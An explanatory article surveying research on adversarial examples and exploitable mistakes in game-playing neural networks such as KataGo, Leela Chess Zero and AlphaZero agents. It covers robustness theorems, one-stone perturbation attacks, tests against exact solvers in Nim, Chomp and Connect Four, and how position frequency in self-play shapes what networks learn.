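An attacker can alter every pixel of a photo by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to a Go board is a whole stone, which may change the right answer.

In chess, a small change to a position can easily change the best move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used pairs of positions that differ by one piece but have different best moves. To create them, the researchers tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. A typical position allows a few hundred such changes, and the researchers almost always found a suitable one. They kept only changes that barely lowered a weaker network's preference for the old move. A good network therefore has to react to some one-piece changes that a weaker one misses, while ignoring those that don't matter.

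Even reflecting a chess position can change its value. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of language models on 500 chess positions, each paired with its left-right mirror image. In 349 of the pairs, castling was possible in the original but not in the mirror image, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent.

In Go, the location of a change can matter more than the number of board points it covers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) concerns programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. These programs identify a zone and show that moves outside it don't affect the group's survival. Adding one stone inside the zone may kill a group that could survive many extra stones outside it.

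Two other differences matter for the theorems. Positions from real games are spread very unevenly over all possible boards, and an opponent can change the board only by making legal moves, and the program answers each one.

### Changing 22 points

The closest theorem about fixed inputs concerns strings of n bits, with every string equally likely. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove that if a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong, then for large n, at least half of all strings are within about 1.17·√n bit changes of a string it gets wrong. A weaker bound of 1.52·√n holds for every n.

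The theorem uses the strictest definition of an adversarial example, which requires the classifier to be wrong about the changed string itself. This definition suits games because an attacker needs the program to make a mistake but doesn't need the new position to resemble the old one.

The proof uses the fact that balls have the fewest close neighbours of any sets of their size. A ball here is a set such as all strings with at most k ones. With 361 bits, about 1% of strings have at most 158 ones, and half have at most 180. Any string in that half can therefore be turned into one of the 1% by changing at most 22 ones to zeros. If the errors are any other set of the same size as that 1%, at least as many strings are within 22 changes of an error.

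Making errors rarer doesn't move them much further away. To raise the error rate from μ to μ′, the attacker needs about

(√n / 2) · (z(μ′) − z(μ))

changes, where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the classifier errs on only one string in a million, 45 changes are enough to reach half of them.

Twenty-two points is a big change to a Go board, since even a much weaker player customarily gets a handicap of at most nine stones. Someone who could rearrange 22 points at will could win almost any game, even if the program made no mistakes.

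The assumption that every string is equally likely also fails for real boards. If each bit stands for a black or white stone, none of the 2^361 strings is a legal position, because every group needs at least one empty point beside it. Each point could instead be black, white or empty with equal probability. If 1% of these arrangements are errors, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent choices, then implies that on average at most √(361 · ln(100) / 2), or about 29, points must change to reach the nearest error. About 1.2% of the arrangements are legal, but nearly all of those look like stones scattered at random.

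Positions from sensible games make up such a tiny share of all positions that they could all fall in the half that the theorem leaves out. Diochnos and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their results do not cover the distributions of images and speech.

### Steering a game towards a mistake

Another theorem drops the assumption of evenly distributed inputs and treats a game as a sequence of moves. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, consider a process with n random steps, in which the probabilities at each step can depend on everything before it. Some event, such as a program throwing away a win, normally happens with probability ε. An attacker sees each step and may replace it with any other step that was possible. For some constant c, the attacker can make the event happen with a probability of at least 1 − δ by replacing at most

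c · √(n · ln(1/(εδ)))

steps.

In an idealised version, the attacker always knows p, the chance that the event will happen if the rest of the process is left alone. At each step, the attacker does the following, for a chosen threshold λ:

1. If the best available step would multiply p by at least e^λ, the attacker uses it.
2. Otherwise, the attacker looks at the random step. If it would divide p by at least e^λ, the attacker uses the best available step instead.
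3. In all other cases, the attacker accepts the random step.

The attacker never lets p fall to zero, so the event always happens. To bound the number of replacements, K, the proof tracks ln p, which must rise from ln ε to 0. Each replacement contributes at least λ to the rise, while random variation costs at most λ²/2 per step on average. The average of K therefore satisfies

λK − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

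and the best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2n · ln(1/ε)).

The main improvement over an earlier method in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, is to measure changes in p as ratios. The earlier method uses the amount a step adds to p or subtracts from it, so if p starts at one in a million, even a drop to zero is too small to trigger a replacement.

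For a game of 200 moves, an error probability of one in a million and a δ of 1%, the limit is about 61c replacements. The idealised proof gives a c of about 2, so the attacker may need as many as 121 replacements, though the average is at most 74. But each player makes only 100 moves, so the guarantee can require more replacements than an opponent has turns. These are upper bounds, and the attacker might need far fewer against a particular program.

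A real attacker would also have to estimate p by simulating the rest of the game many times. When p is around one in a million, a single reliable estimate takes many millions of simulated games.

### An opponent controls only half the moves

The attacker in the theorem can replace the program's moves as well as the opponent's. In an ordinary game, the opponent can choose only its own moves, and whether that is enough to exploit the program depends on what causes the program's mistake.

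Suppose a program and its opponent take turns tossing coins, 100 each. The program always tosses fairly, but the opponent can choose how its coins land. The program loses if at least 134 of the 200 coins land heads. If both players tossed fairly, the program would lose about once in a million games. An opponent who always chooses heads needs only 34 heads from the program's 100 tosses, and wins more than 99.9% of games.

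Now suppose the program loses only if its own first 20 tosses are all heads. This also happens about once in a million games, but the opponent can't make it more likely. The attacker in the theorem could change the program's tails to heads, about ten on average.

An attacker may also succeed only partially. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) gives an example in which each of n players sends a 0 with probability 1/n and a 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if nobody sends a 0. With 200 players, this happens 37% of the time. An attacker who controls 100 of them can raise the chance only to 61%, even if they can choose which players to control as the process goes along, provided they must choose before seeing each player's message. An attacker who can replace messages after seeing them can always make the result 1, and needs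 to replace only one message on average.

Berman, Haitner and Tentes (2021), in *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions*, study two-player games with two outcomes and no hidden information. They show that if the opponent's best strategy causes a mistake with probability 1 − α, there is a collection of mistake-free plays, some counted only in part, whose total probability is α whatever the opponent does. In the game that depends on the program's first 20 tosses, this collection contains every mistake-free play. In the example with 200 steps, α is about 39%.

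Other theorems cover attackers who choose a fixed set of players to control. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) proves that a small share of the players can sometimes control the result when there are enough players and few enough rounds. The bound includes a constant of 10 million, so it is useless for a game of 200 moves. An attacker in Go also can't choose which moves to control, because the rules determine who moves when.

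An opponent can most easily steer a program into a mistake when the program plays without randomness, since the opponent can repeat a line that beat it before. But programs usually add randomness to their own moves during self-play. If a mistake occurs only after the program has made one of these unusual moves, an opponent may be unable to cause it when the randomness is switched off.

### Adding one or two stones

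In 2022, Lan and colleagues tested whether small changes to real positions could mislead strong Go programs. They used 99 games, including AlphaGo Zero's self-play, AlphaGo Master's games against human champions and the finals of two professional tournaments. In each position they added either one stone or one black and one white stone, without changing whose turn it was.

They put these stones inside territory that already belonged to one player, where an extra move is usually wasted. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning, computed with 800 visits, by at most 10 percentage points.

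The researchers looked for mistakes in a program's estimates and in its moves. An attack on an estimate succeeded if the estimate was within 15 points of the examiner's before the change and at least 50 points away afterwards. An attack on a move succeeded if the program chose a good move before the change and one that lost at least 50 points afterwards, even though the original move was still good.

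Without search, all four programs in the study were easy to mislead. With up to two added stones, the researchers found wrong estimates in 98% to 100% of games and losing moves in 92% to 97%. They tested search only on KataGo, using 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
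|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives the 58% figure for losing moves, but the detailed results give it for wrong estimates. Fifty visits is also far fewer than the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero used, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the remaining mistakes would disappear with more search.

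Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly recognised 90% of the changes as meaningless. They identified all the bad moves by networks without search as mistakes, but only 70% of those by programs with search.

The percentages are the share of games in which the attack found at least one mistake. On average, a game had about 600,000 altered positions that the attack could test. Against KataGo with 50 visits, it evaluated an average of roughly 76,000 positions per game when looking for wrong estimates and 90,000 when looking for losing moves. If those averages include failed attacks, the success rate in both cases is about one per 130,000 positions evaluated. The geometric argument implies that almost every position has a mistake close to it, whereas this experiment found at least one such position in most games.

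Some of the weakness came from the record of recent moves rather than the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues noticed that KataGo relied too heavily on the last move. They averaged the network's move probabilities over the actual order of moves and a rearranged order. Without search, averaging reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%, and that of attacks using up to two stones from 100% to 89%.

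The method also worked in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. On a 9×9 board, the researchers tested a network that had beaten a simpler search program in all 1,000 games. In half of 20 games, they found that the network made mistakes the simpler program could recognise.

However, an opponent could not create these positions just by adding the same moves to a game, because leaving the turn unchanged requires the program to waste a move too, by playing a meaningless stone or passing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that the altered record therefore includes a poor move by KataGo, and that an attacker who could force its moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to guide programs into the positions they found.

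*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests of the chess program Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or reflecting such a board doesn't change its value, so if the program's estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and no examiner is needed to detect the error. But such positions are rare in master-level games, and an inconsistent estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a losing move.

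*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how tense a position is by adding stones at random. It compared samples of 1 to 100 stone placements and found that the sample size made little difference to the average result. Samples that small would almost never reveal a mistake that occurs once in 130,000 altered positions.

An agent's estimates can be unreliable even when its moves are perfect. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that AlphaZero's move probabilities and its estimates of winning contradicted each other in many positions. Its estimates generalised poorly even though its policy was optimal. Changing the training method reduced the error on unfamiliar positions by up to 50%, but an opponent could not have exploited the optimal policy even before the change.

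## Experiments in solved games, where every mistake can be counted

When a game has an exact solver, researchers can train an AlphaZero-style agent by self-play and then compare each of its moves with perfect play, rather than relying on a stronger program to identify mistakes. These experiments can also help show whether a mistake occurs because the network is too small to represent perfect play or because training didn't find the right parameters even though they exist.

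### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents to play Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. The player who moves first can force a win, but only by starting in the centre column.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. A player picks a remaining square and removes it, along with every square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The first player can always force a win on a grid of more than one square. If taking only the bottom-right square were a losing start, the opponent would have a winning reply, but the first player could have made that move first. This proof doesn't show which move wins, and nobody knows a simple rule for finding a winning move on rectangular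 boards in general.

Each agent had a network with nine blocks and used 800 visits per move. Training took 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. For each setting, Kong and colleagues trained three agents from different random seeds, had them play a total of 60 games against themselves, and compared their moves with the solver's. They also tested the agents on a few dozen positions produced by random moves. A second type of agent received the solver's best moves as extra training labels.

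| Game | Training | Perfect games | Moves matching the solver | Random positions matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
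| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures overstate how badly the agents play. The solver ranks fast wins above slow ones and slow losses above fast ones, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake even though it still wins. But some mistakes were serious, as in a sample game where the agent trained only by self-play opened two columns away from the centre and turned a won game into a lost one.

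The Chomp figures include only moves from winning positions, where every mistake gives the opponent a winning position. On both rectangular boards, the agents trained only by self-play made a mistake on the first move in all 60 games. An opponent can exploit this without steering the game toward a particular position. An agent that always opens with a losing move is maximally exploitable as first player.

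The same kind of agent did well on square boards, where the first player has a simple strategy. The player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. In the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agent followed this strategy without a mistake.

### The same network with better labels

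Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failures in Chomp. The remaining squares always form a staircase shape, so the 10×11 board has only about 353,000 positions. A table with one best move for each position would take up about 300 kilobytes. The network's main layers have about 2.7 million parameters, which take up over 10 megabytes at four bytes each.

The labelled agents provide more direct evidence. They used the same network design, search and number of games, but training also pushed the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. On the 10×11 board, they played all 60 games perfectly, while the agents trained by self-play alone played none perfectly. The network could therefore represent play that was perfect in those games, but self-play alone had not found it.

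Self-play can produce poor training data because the players' mistakes affect the results. If a player wins from a lost position because the opponent blunders, the network learns to rate that position as a win. In the test games of the agents trained without solver labels, the player to move went on to win from 14% of lost positions in Connect Four and 3% to 4% of those in Chomp. These figures don't include won positions that the player to move went on to lose.

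The labels did not consistently make such reversals rarer. The reversal rate rose to 17% in Connect Four and from 3% to 14% on the 9×10 Chomp board, but fell from 4% to zero on the 10×11 board. Kong and colleagues consider a weak training signal a plausible explanation for the self-play agents' mistakes, but say their experiments do not fully isolate it.

An agent can play perfect games and still make mistakes in other positions. On the 10×11 board, the labelled agents made all 793 winning moves in their games but chose a losing move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Random moves by both sides produced those positions, so an opponent might not be able to force the agents into any of them.

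The 60 games don't establish a weak solution either, because the opponent was always a copy of the agent. Researchers could check for one by fixing the agent's replies and following every possible move by the opponent. This would be practical with at most 353,000 positions, but Kong and colleagues did not do it.

The labelled agents did the reverse on the 9×10 board, where they got all 34 random positions right but played only 34 of 60 games perfectly. This may be chance, since they made mistakes on about 5% of their moves in the full games, and an agent with that error rate would get all 34 positions right about one time in six.

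### A simple rule that self-play does not find

The contrast between what a network can represent and what it learns is even clearer in Nim. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. These games have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 positions, and the nim-sum rule gives perfect play in all of them.

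Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it plays perfectly from the starting position (a weak solution) and an expert if it plays perfectly from every position (a strong solution).

They illustrate the difference with a game that has one heap of two objects and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. After that, every move removes one heap of one, so neither player can change the result. An agent can become a champion by memorising that opening move. To become an expert, it must also know how many objects to take from the heap of two when some of the other heaps are gone. The right number depends on whether an odd or even number of heaps of one remain.

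The agents learned less as the number of heaps grew. With seven heaps, the network's top-ranked move was correct about as often as a random move, and the network identified the winning side correctly only about half the time.

With five heaps, those judgements were 90% accurate over all positions, but a network that labelled every position as won would score the same, because exactly one position in ten is lost for the player to move. The network's moves are better evidence that it learned something, since they were clearly better than random ones.

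Zhou and Riis assessed the champion level by rating each agent against its own earlier versions. The ratings rose during training, though the seven-heap agent's stopped rising after about 420 rounds. These ratings, like KataGo's, don't show how an agent would do against a perfect opponent.

Search sometimes failed to correct the network. In one position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 objects, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight. Even after more than 4 million visits, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

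However, an opponent can't exploit this mistake. The position arises only if the opponent moves first and takes two from the heap of seven, or if the agent takes one from that heap and the opponent then takes another. Either way, the opponent has given up a forced win, and the agent fails to take advantage of the opponent's error. When the agent moves first, the network strongly favors taking the entire heap of nine, which wins and prevents the position from arising.

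The seven-heap agent's failure is more serious because it occurs on the first move. The network assigned nearly equal probabilities to all 49 opening moves and rated the resulting positions as close to even. The search made more than 4 million visits, but only 1.2% went to one winning move and 0.7% to another.

Zhou and Riis conclude that their method can handle fewer than 10 heaps, though they would have expected 50 or more. Their experiments stop at seven heaps, where the network already performs close to chance, so they do not show the exact number of heaps at which learning fails.

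### Why training misses the rule

The difficulty may come from parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The nim-sum consists of one parity for each binary digit of the heap sizes. A rule that uses only 19 of 20 random bits can guess the parity of all 20 correctly only half the time, the same as a rule that uses none of them.

Neural networks usually learn through many small changes that each reduce the error a little. With parity, a partly correct rule may not reduce the error at all, so training provides little information about which changes would help. Go is easier in this respect, because part of the board usually gives some evidence of who is ahead. Mistaken results from self-play make parity even harder to learn. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than guessing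 on moderately long strings.

They ran two controlled tests on the five-heap game. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's top-ranked move was correct in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. The self-play games therefore contained useful information that the network failed to learn. But the table's estimates of who was winning were about as accurate as the network's. This is puzzling if parity was the main obstacle, because who is winning depends directly on the nim-sum.

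In the second test, each player owned some of the heaps and could take objects only from those. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program and its way of representing positions could work. But the new game is easier in almost every respect, so the test doesn't isolate parity as the cause.

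Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that one restricted kind of network can't play Nim perfectly from every position on boards of all sizes. The proof covers families of polynomial-size networks with a fixed number of layers, whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited set of values however large the input is. Such a family can't compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs, which perfect play requires. The theorem doesn't explain the failure with seven heaps, because ordinary networks can have larger thresholds and negative weights, which it doesn't cover.

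Riis also shows that seeing the previous position as well as the current one can make the problem easier. Suppose a player has just moved to a position with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent then changes one heap. By comparing the positions before and after that change, the player can work out how to restore the nim-sum to zero without calculating it for the whole board. With a million labelled examples of 20-heap Nim, a network that saw both positions learned to do this, while one that saw only the current position did poorly.

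Kong and colleagues tried a similar idea in Chomp by giving the network the three most recent positions, but it did not help. The share of correct moves fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9×10 board and hardly changed on the 10×11 board. They point out that a Chomp move can remove a large block of squares, so comparing positions doesn't reveal a simple correction the way it does in Nim.

Choosing a network's parameters directly avoids the problem of learning them. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model work out every parameter of a network from the rules of a game, without any training. The resulting Nim network played perfectly in every position of the version tested.

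The same study used this approach for nine other games. When the rules built into a network were not enough, the study added a table of exceptions. Nim needed none, a small version of Connect Four needed 7 per thousand positions, and two chess endgames needed an entry for every position. These numbers measure how large a network this method required, and a better method might need a much smaller one. In Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, the network needed 890 exceptions per thousand positions, although a known short formula identifies all the lost positions.

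### Stronger programs in chess and Go endgames

The agents for Nim and Chomp were small, but researchers have also compared leading programs with perfect play in endgames. Chess tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test two networks from Leela Chess Zero, one from very early in training and the other the best in its series as of May 2021. They tested every three- and four-piece position in which a mistake could change the result, leaving out trivial endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so slow wins were acceptable.

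Training and search each removed most of the mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions. The early network made mistakes in 10% of them without search and 0.83% with a 400-visit search. The stronger network made mistakes in 0.23% without search and 0.0035%, or 714 positions, with a 400-visit search. With search, it made no mistakes in any three-piece position.

More search did not always help immediately. In one position, the stronger network ranked a winning pawn move first, but searches of up to 1,600 visits chose a king move that only drew. The search settled on the winning move after about 2,700 visits.

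Endgames with more pieces seem to be harder. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a later version of Leela without search. It made mistakes in 0.13% of three-piece positions, 0.9% of four-piece positions and 1.7% of a sample of five-piece positions. But the three groups contain different kinds of endgame. These also aren't the error rates of the strongest Leela, because Sadmine and colleagues matched the strength of the Leela they tested to another program's at a rating of 2850.

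Serious mistakes can also occur in real games. Zhou and Riis describe a game between Leela and Stockfish 12 in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. When they analysed the position, Leela still hadn't found the checkmate after more than a million visits.

Go has no comparable tablebases, but programs can exactly solve endgames that split into independent areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested an 18-block KataGo network on 22 problems in which White can win by half a point. The network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, the figures were 94% and 98%.

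They also had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the solver from the easier positions. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of these games. In the rest, it made mistakes that the solver exploited to win.

Even much larger searches did not solve every problem. One problem had a single winning move, but after 25,600 visits KataGo was spending almost all of its search on a losing move. These endgames come from a mathematical book on Go and contain many moves of nearly equal value. They show that a superhuman program can misjudge small differences, but such positions may be rare in real games.

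### Whether an opponent can cause the mistakes

The agents in the Chomp and Nim experiments had very little training compared with strong programs. KataGo's current training run has about 15,000 times as many games as each Chomp agent had. Larger Connect Four networks have come close to perfect play, so a small network's mistakes do not show that networks must always make mistakes. Kong and colleagues also used only three random seeds and tested only the final version of each agent.

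Zhou and Riis chose Nim because they expected parity to cause trouble. Their network also read the heaps in order, although order makes no difference in Nim, and they acknowledge that another design might learn better. Go could contain situations that depend on parity, but the results in Nim don't show how common or important those situations are.

Mistake counts alone are also a poor measure of exploitability. To use one of the 714 four-piece positions in which Leela erred, an opponent would have to steer a full game into it from the 32-piece starting position. Leela could avoid these particular mistakes by consulting a tablebase.

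In *Evaluating AlphaZero in a Strongly Solved Game*, Karki (2024) trained AlphaZero agents to play two-player Chinese Checkers on 4×4 and 5×5 boards and evaluated them using an exact solver and opponents designed to exploit them. The agents chose correct moves less often in positions outside their training data, and the adversarial opponents used these weaknesses to draw them into mistakes. This supports the coverage argument even in very small games. But the agents also made some losing moves in positions they had seen during training, so gaps in the training data were not the only cause.

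As a remedy, Karki proposes training the agent on the solver's correct answers as well as on self-play, but no solver can provide those answers for full-size Go.

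## Experiments on how often a position must occur before a network learns it

In self-play, a few positions come up in almost every game, and most come up once or never. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how this affects what AlphaZero-style agents learn in four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, players try to line up pieces. Pentago players add marbles to a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board after placing each marble, and try to get five in a row. In checkers and Oware, players capture pieces, which in Oware are seeds moved around 12 pits.

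### Why a few positions dominate

Neumann and Gros counted how often each position occurred and ranked the positions from most to least common. A position's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where n is its rank. In Connect Four and Pentago, α was between about 0.8 and 1.0, and it was within or close to that range in all four games. When α is 1, the position at rank 1,000 is a thousandth as common as the one at rank 1.

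Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar power law, known as Zipf's law, and so do the frequencies of the openings people choose in Go and chess. The pattern in these agents' games comes mainly from the branching of the game tree. It doesn't depend on human taste, since the agents never saw a human game.

Suppose a game offers three moves on every turn, the players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position:

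| Moves played | Number of positions | Share of games reaching each one | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1/9 | 4–12 |
| 3 | 27 | 1/27 | 13–39 |
| 4 | 81 | 1/81 | 40–120 |

Each extra move makes a position a third as common and roughly triples its rank. Frequency multiplied by rank therefore stays between a third and one and a half, so apart from the steps, frequency follows a power law with an exponent of 1. Real games have less regular trees, and players prefer some moves to others, both of which smooth out the steps. Neumann and Gros found a fairly smooth power law even with random play in Connect Four and Pentago.

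### Accuracy on common and rare positions

Neumann and Gros compared each network's estimates of Connect Four results with an exact solver's answers. The average squared error rose as positions became rarer. Larger networks had smaller errors.

The rare positions were easier to solve by search, since they mostly occur late in the game, when few moves remain. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank. Yet the networks were most accurate on the positions that are hardest to solve by search, presumably because those positions came up so often in training.

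Neumann and Gros conclude that agents learn positions in descending order of frequency. For Connect Four, they infer this from the errors of trained networks of different sizes. Common positions in that game are also early ones, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of frequency from the effect of coming early in the game. It also leaves out every position that appeared only once in the data. These were the majority of distinct positions, and they are the ones that would most interest an opponent looking for gaps.

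Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that in both Connect Four and Pentago, a fully trained network scores about 88% against one with a tenth as many parameters, until play is close to perfect. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, equivalent to scoring about 49% against it, but the solver isn't designed to steer games toward positions that the agent misjudges.

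The same study found that a network's error on solver-labelled positions poorly predicted how its playing strength would grow with size. The error is an average over many positions, so it gives equal weight to mistakes that decide games and mistakes that hardly matter.

### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros found that agents' strength in Oware and checkers increased with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern called inverse scaling. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger, so the agents that showed this pattern had not reached perfect play.

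Checkers and Oware have unusual game trees because captures empty the board, so a huge number of different games end in a small number of similar positions. For example, two opposing kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Some late positions are therefore as common in training as openings. In Oware, the 100 most common positions were all openings, but from around rank 164 onwards, more than 80% were late positions.

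In Oware, larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones on late positions but less accurate on early ones. As the largest network trained, its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. These errors were measured against the results of the agents' own games, which may differ from the results of perfect play.

Improving at late positions isn't worth getting worse at the opening, because a short search can usually solve late positions anyway, while a mistake in the opening can affect the whole game.

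Neumann and Gros propose a mechanism for this but have not demonstrated it. As an agent improves, the typical result from an early position changes, while a position near the end of the game keeps the same result throughout training. Earlier research found that changing targets can leave some of a network's neurons inactive. A large network that has already fitted thousands of late positions might then retain those but fail to relearn the openings.

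Other evidence suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. Removing late positions from the training data was not enough to fix the problem. In all but the largest Oware networks, the error jumped by up to a factor of ten at the rank where late positions start to dominate, although the positions just before and after that rank are about equally common. The evidence from checkers is weaker, because late positions become common there more gradually.

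Go may not have this problem, since its games usually end with the board full of stones, which can be arranged in a vast number of ways. Still, the result contradicts the idea that adding parameters always makes a network more accurate on the positions that matter.

### What a tenfold larger network would add

The idea that networks learn in order of frequency comes from a theory of language models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a task consists of separate skills, that each skill takes the same number of parameters, and that a network learns the most frequently used skills first. Under these assumptions, a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills.

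They tested this on artificial data with 500 tasks, each requiring the network to find the parity of three particular bits out of 100. Task frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and each task was learned fairly suddenly once the network or the data set was large enough. Errors in Connect Four changed much more smoothly with rank, probably because board positions are not separate skills.

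It is still useful to work out what the theory would imply if they were. Suppose a game has 10^12 positions, somewhat fewer than Connect Four, and their frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The n most common positions then make up this share of all the positions that occur in play:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10^12) ≈ (ln n + 0.58) / 28.2

A network that has learned the million most common positions leaves 49% of play unlearned. A network ten times as large learns 9 million more positions, but 41% of play is still unlearned. Each further tenfold increase reduces the unlearned share by another 8 percentage points, and the network would have to be a million times its original size to learn everything. With an exponent of 0.8, the first tenfold increase would reduce the unlearned share only from 94% to 90%.

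The last position that the larger network learns is the one at rank 10 million. If games last 40 moves, this position comes up about once in 7 million games, unless an opponent can force it.

This calculation underestimates real networks, which don't learn each position separately. KataGo plays well in positions it has never seen because the same patterns of stones occur in many positions. A network can also guess correctly in a position it hasn't learned, and search can correct a wrong guess. But the reasoning behind the calculation could apply to patterns too, in which case networks would learn the rarest patterns last.

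The network also needs enough examples. Michaud and colleagues assume that it learns a skill only after seeing a fixed number of examples of that skill. With an exponent of 1, learning ten times as many skills then takes ten times as much data. The theory does not specify the number of examples, and none of these experiments measured it for individual board positions.

### Training on a different mix of positions

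If rarity is what makes some positions a problem, developers could make those positions more common in training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested a simple version of this in chess. They took positions from a million human games and had the chess program Stockfish evaluate every legal move. They then trained one network of 9 million parameters with every distinct position equally likely to be chosen, and another of the same size with positions as common as in the original games, so that it saw standard openings over and over.

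The network trained on the even mix solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, and the one trained on the natural mix solved 49.9%. The first network also agreed with Stockfish's best move more often, 63.0% against 48.2%, but that test favoured it by using an even mix too. The puzzles are a fairer comparison, and few of their starting positions were in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of positions explains the difference, but they did not test this separately. The experiment used Stockfish to label the positions, whereas a self-play program can learn only from its own search and the results of its own games.

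Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, changed where self-play games start. Standard AlphaZero starts every training game from the beginning and picks moves at random only during the first few turns, so it explores later positions less. Their method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many of its games from those. It visited more distinct positions than standard AlphaZero, especially late in the game.

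After equal amounts of training, four versions of Go-Exploit scored 64% to 67% against standard AlphaZero in 9×9 Go and 59% to 64% in Connect Four. In 9×9 Go, their average squared error in predicting results from positions reached in search was 0.165 to 0.179, compared with 0.244 for AlphaZero.

Shorter games, as well as better coverage, may explain Go-Exploit's gain. Games that start in the middle end sooner, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many and had more independent results to learn from. The gain was mostly in speed, since standard AlphaZero eventually reached a similar win rate against a fixed reference program in 9×9 Go, and could do so in Connect Four with different settings.

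Go-Exploit picks positions from its archive without regard to how well the network already handles them. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead favours positions with high regret. A position's regret is the average squared difference between the final result and the program's estimates from that position onwards. A second network picks out positions likely to have high regret from games and searches, and self-play returns to them until their regret falls.

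The regret-based method clearly improved a program that was already strong. Tsai and colleagues started from a 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After 40 more rounds of training, the win rate rose to 78.2% with the regret-based method but did not change meaningfully with ordinary AlphaZero training (70.2%) or Go-Exploit (69.2%).

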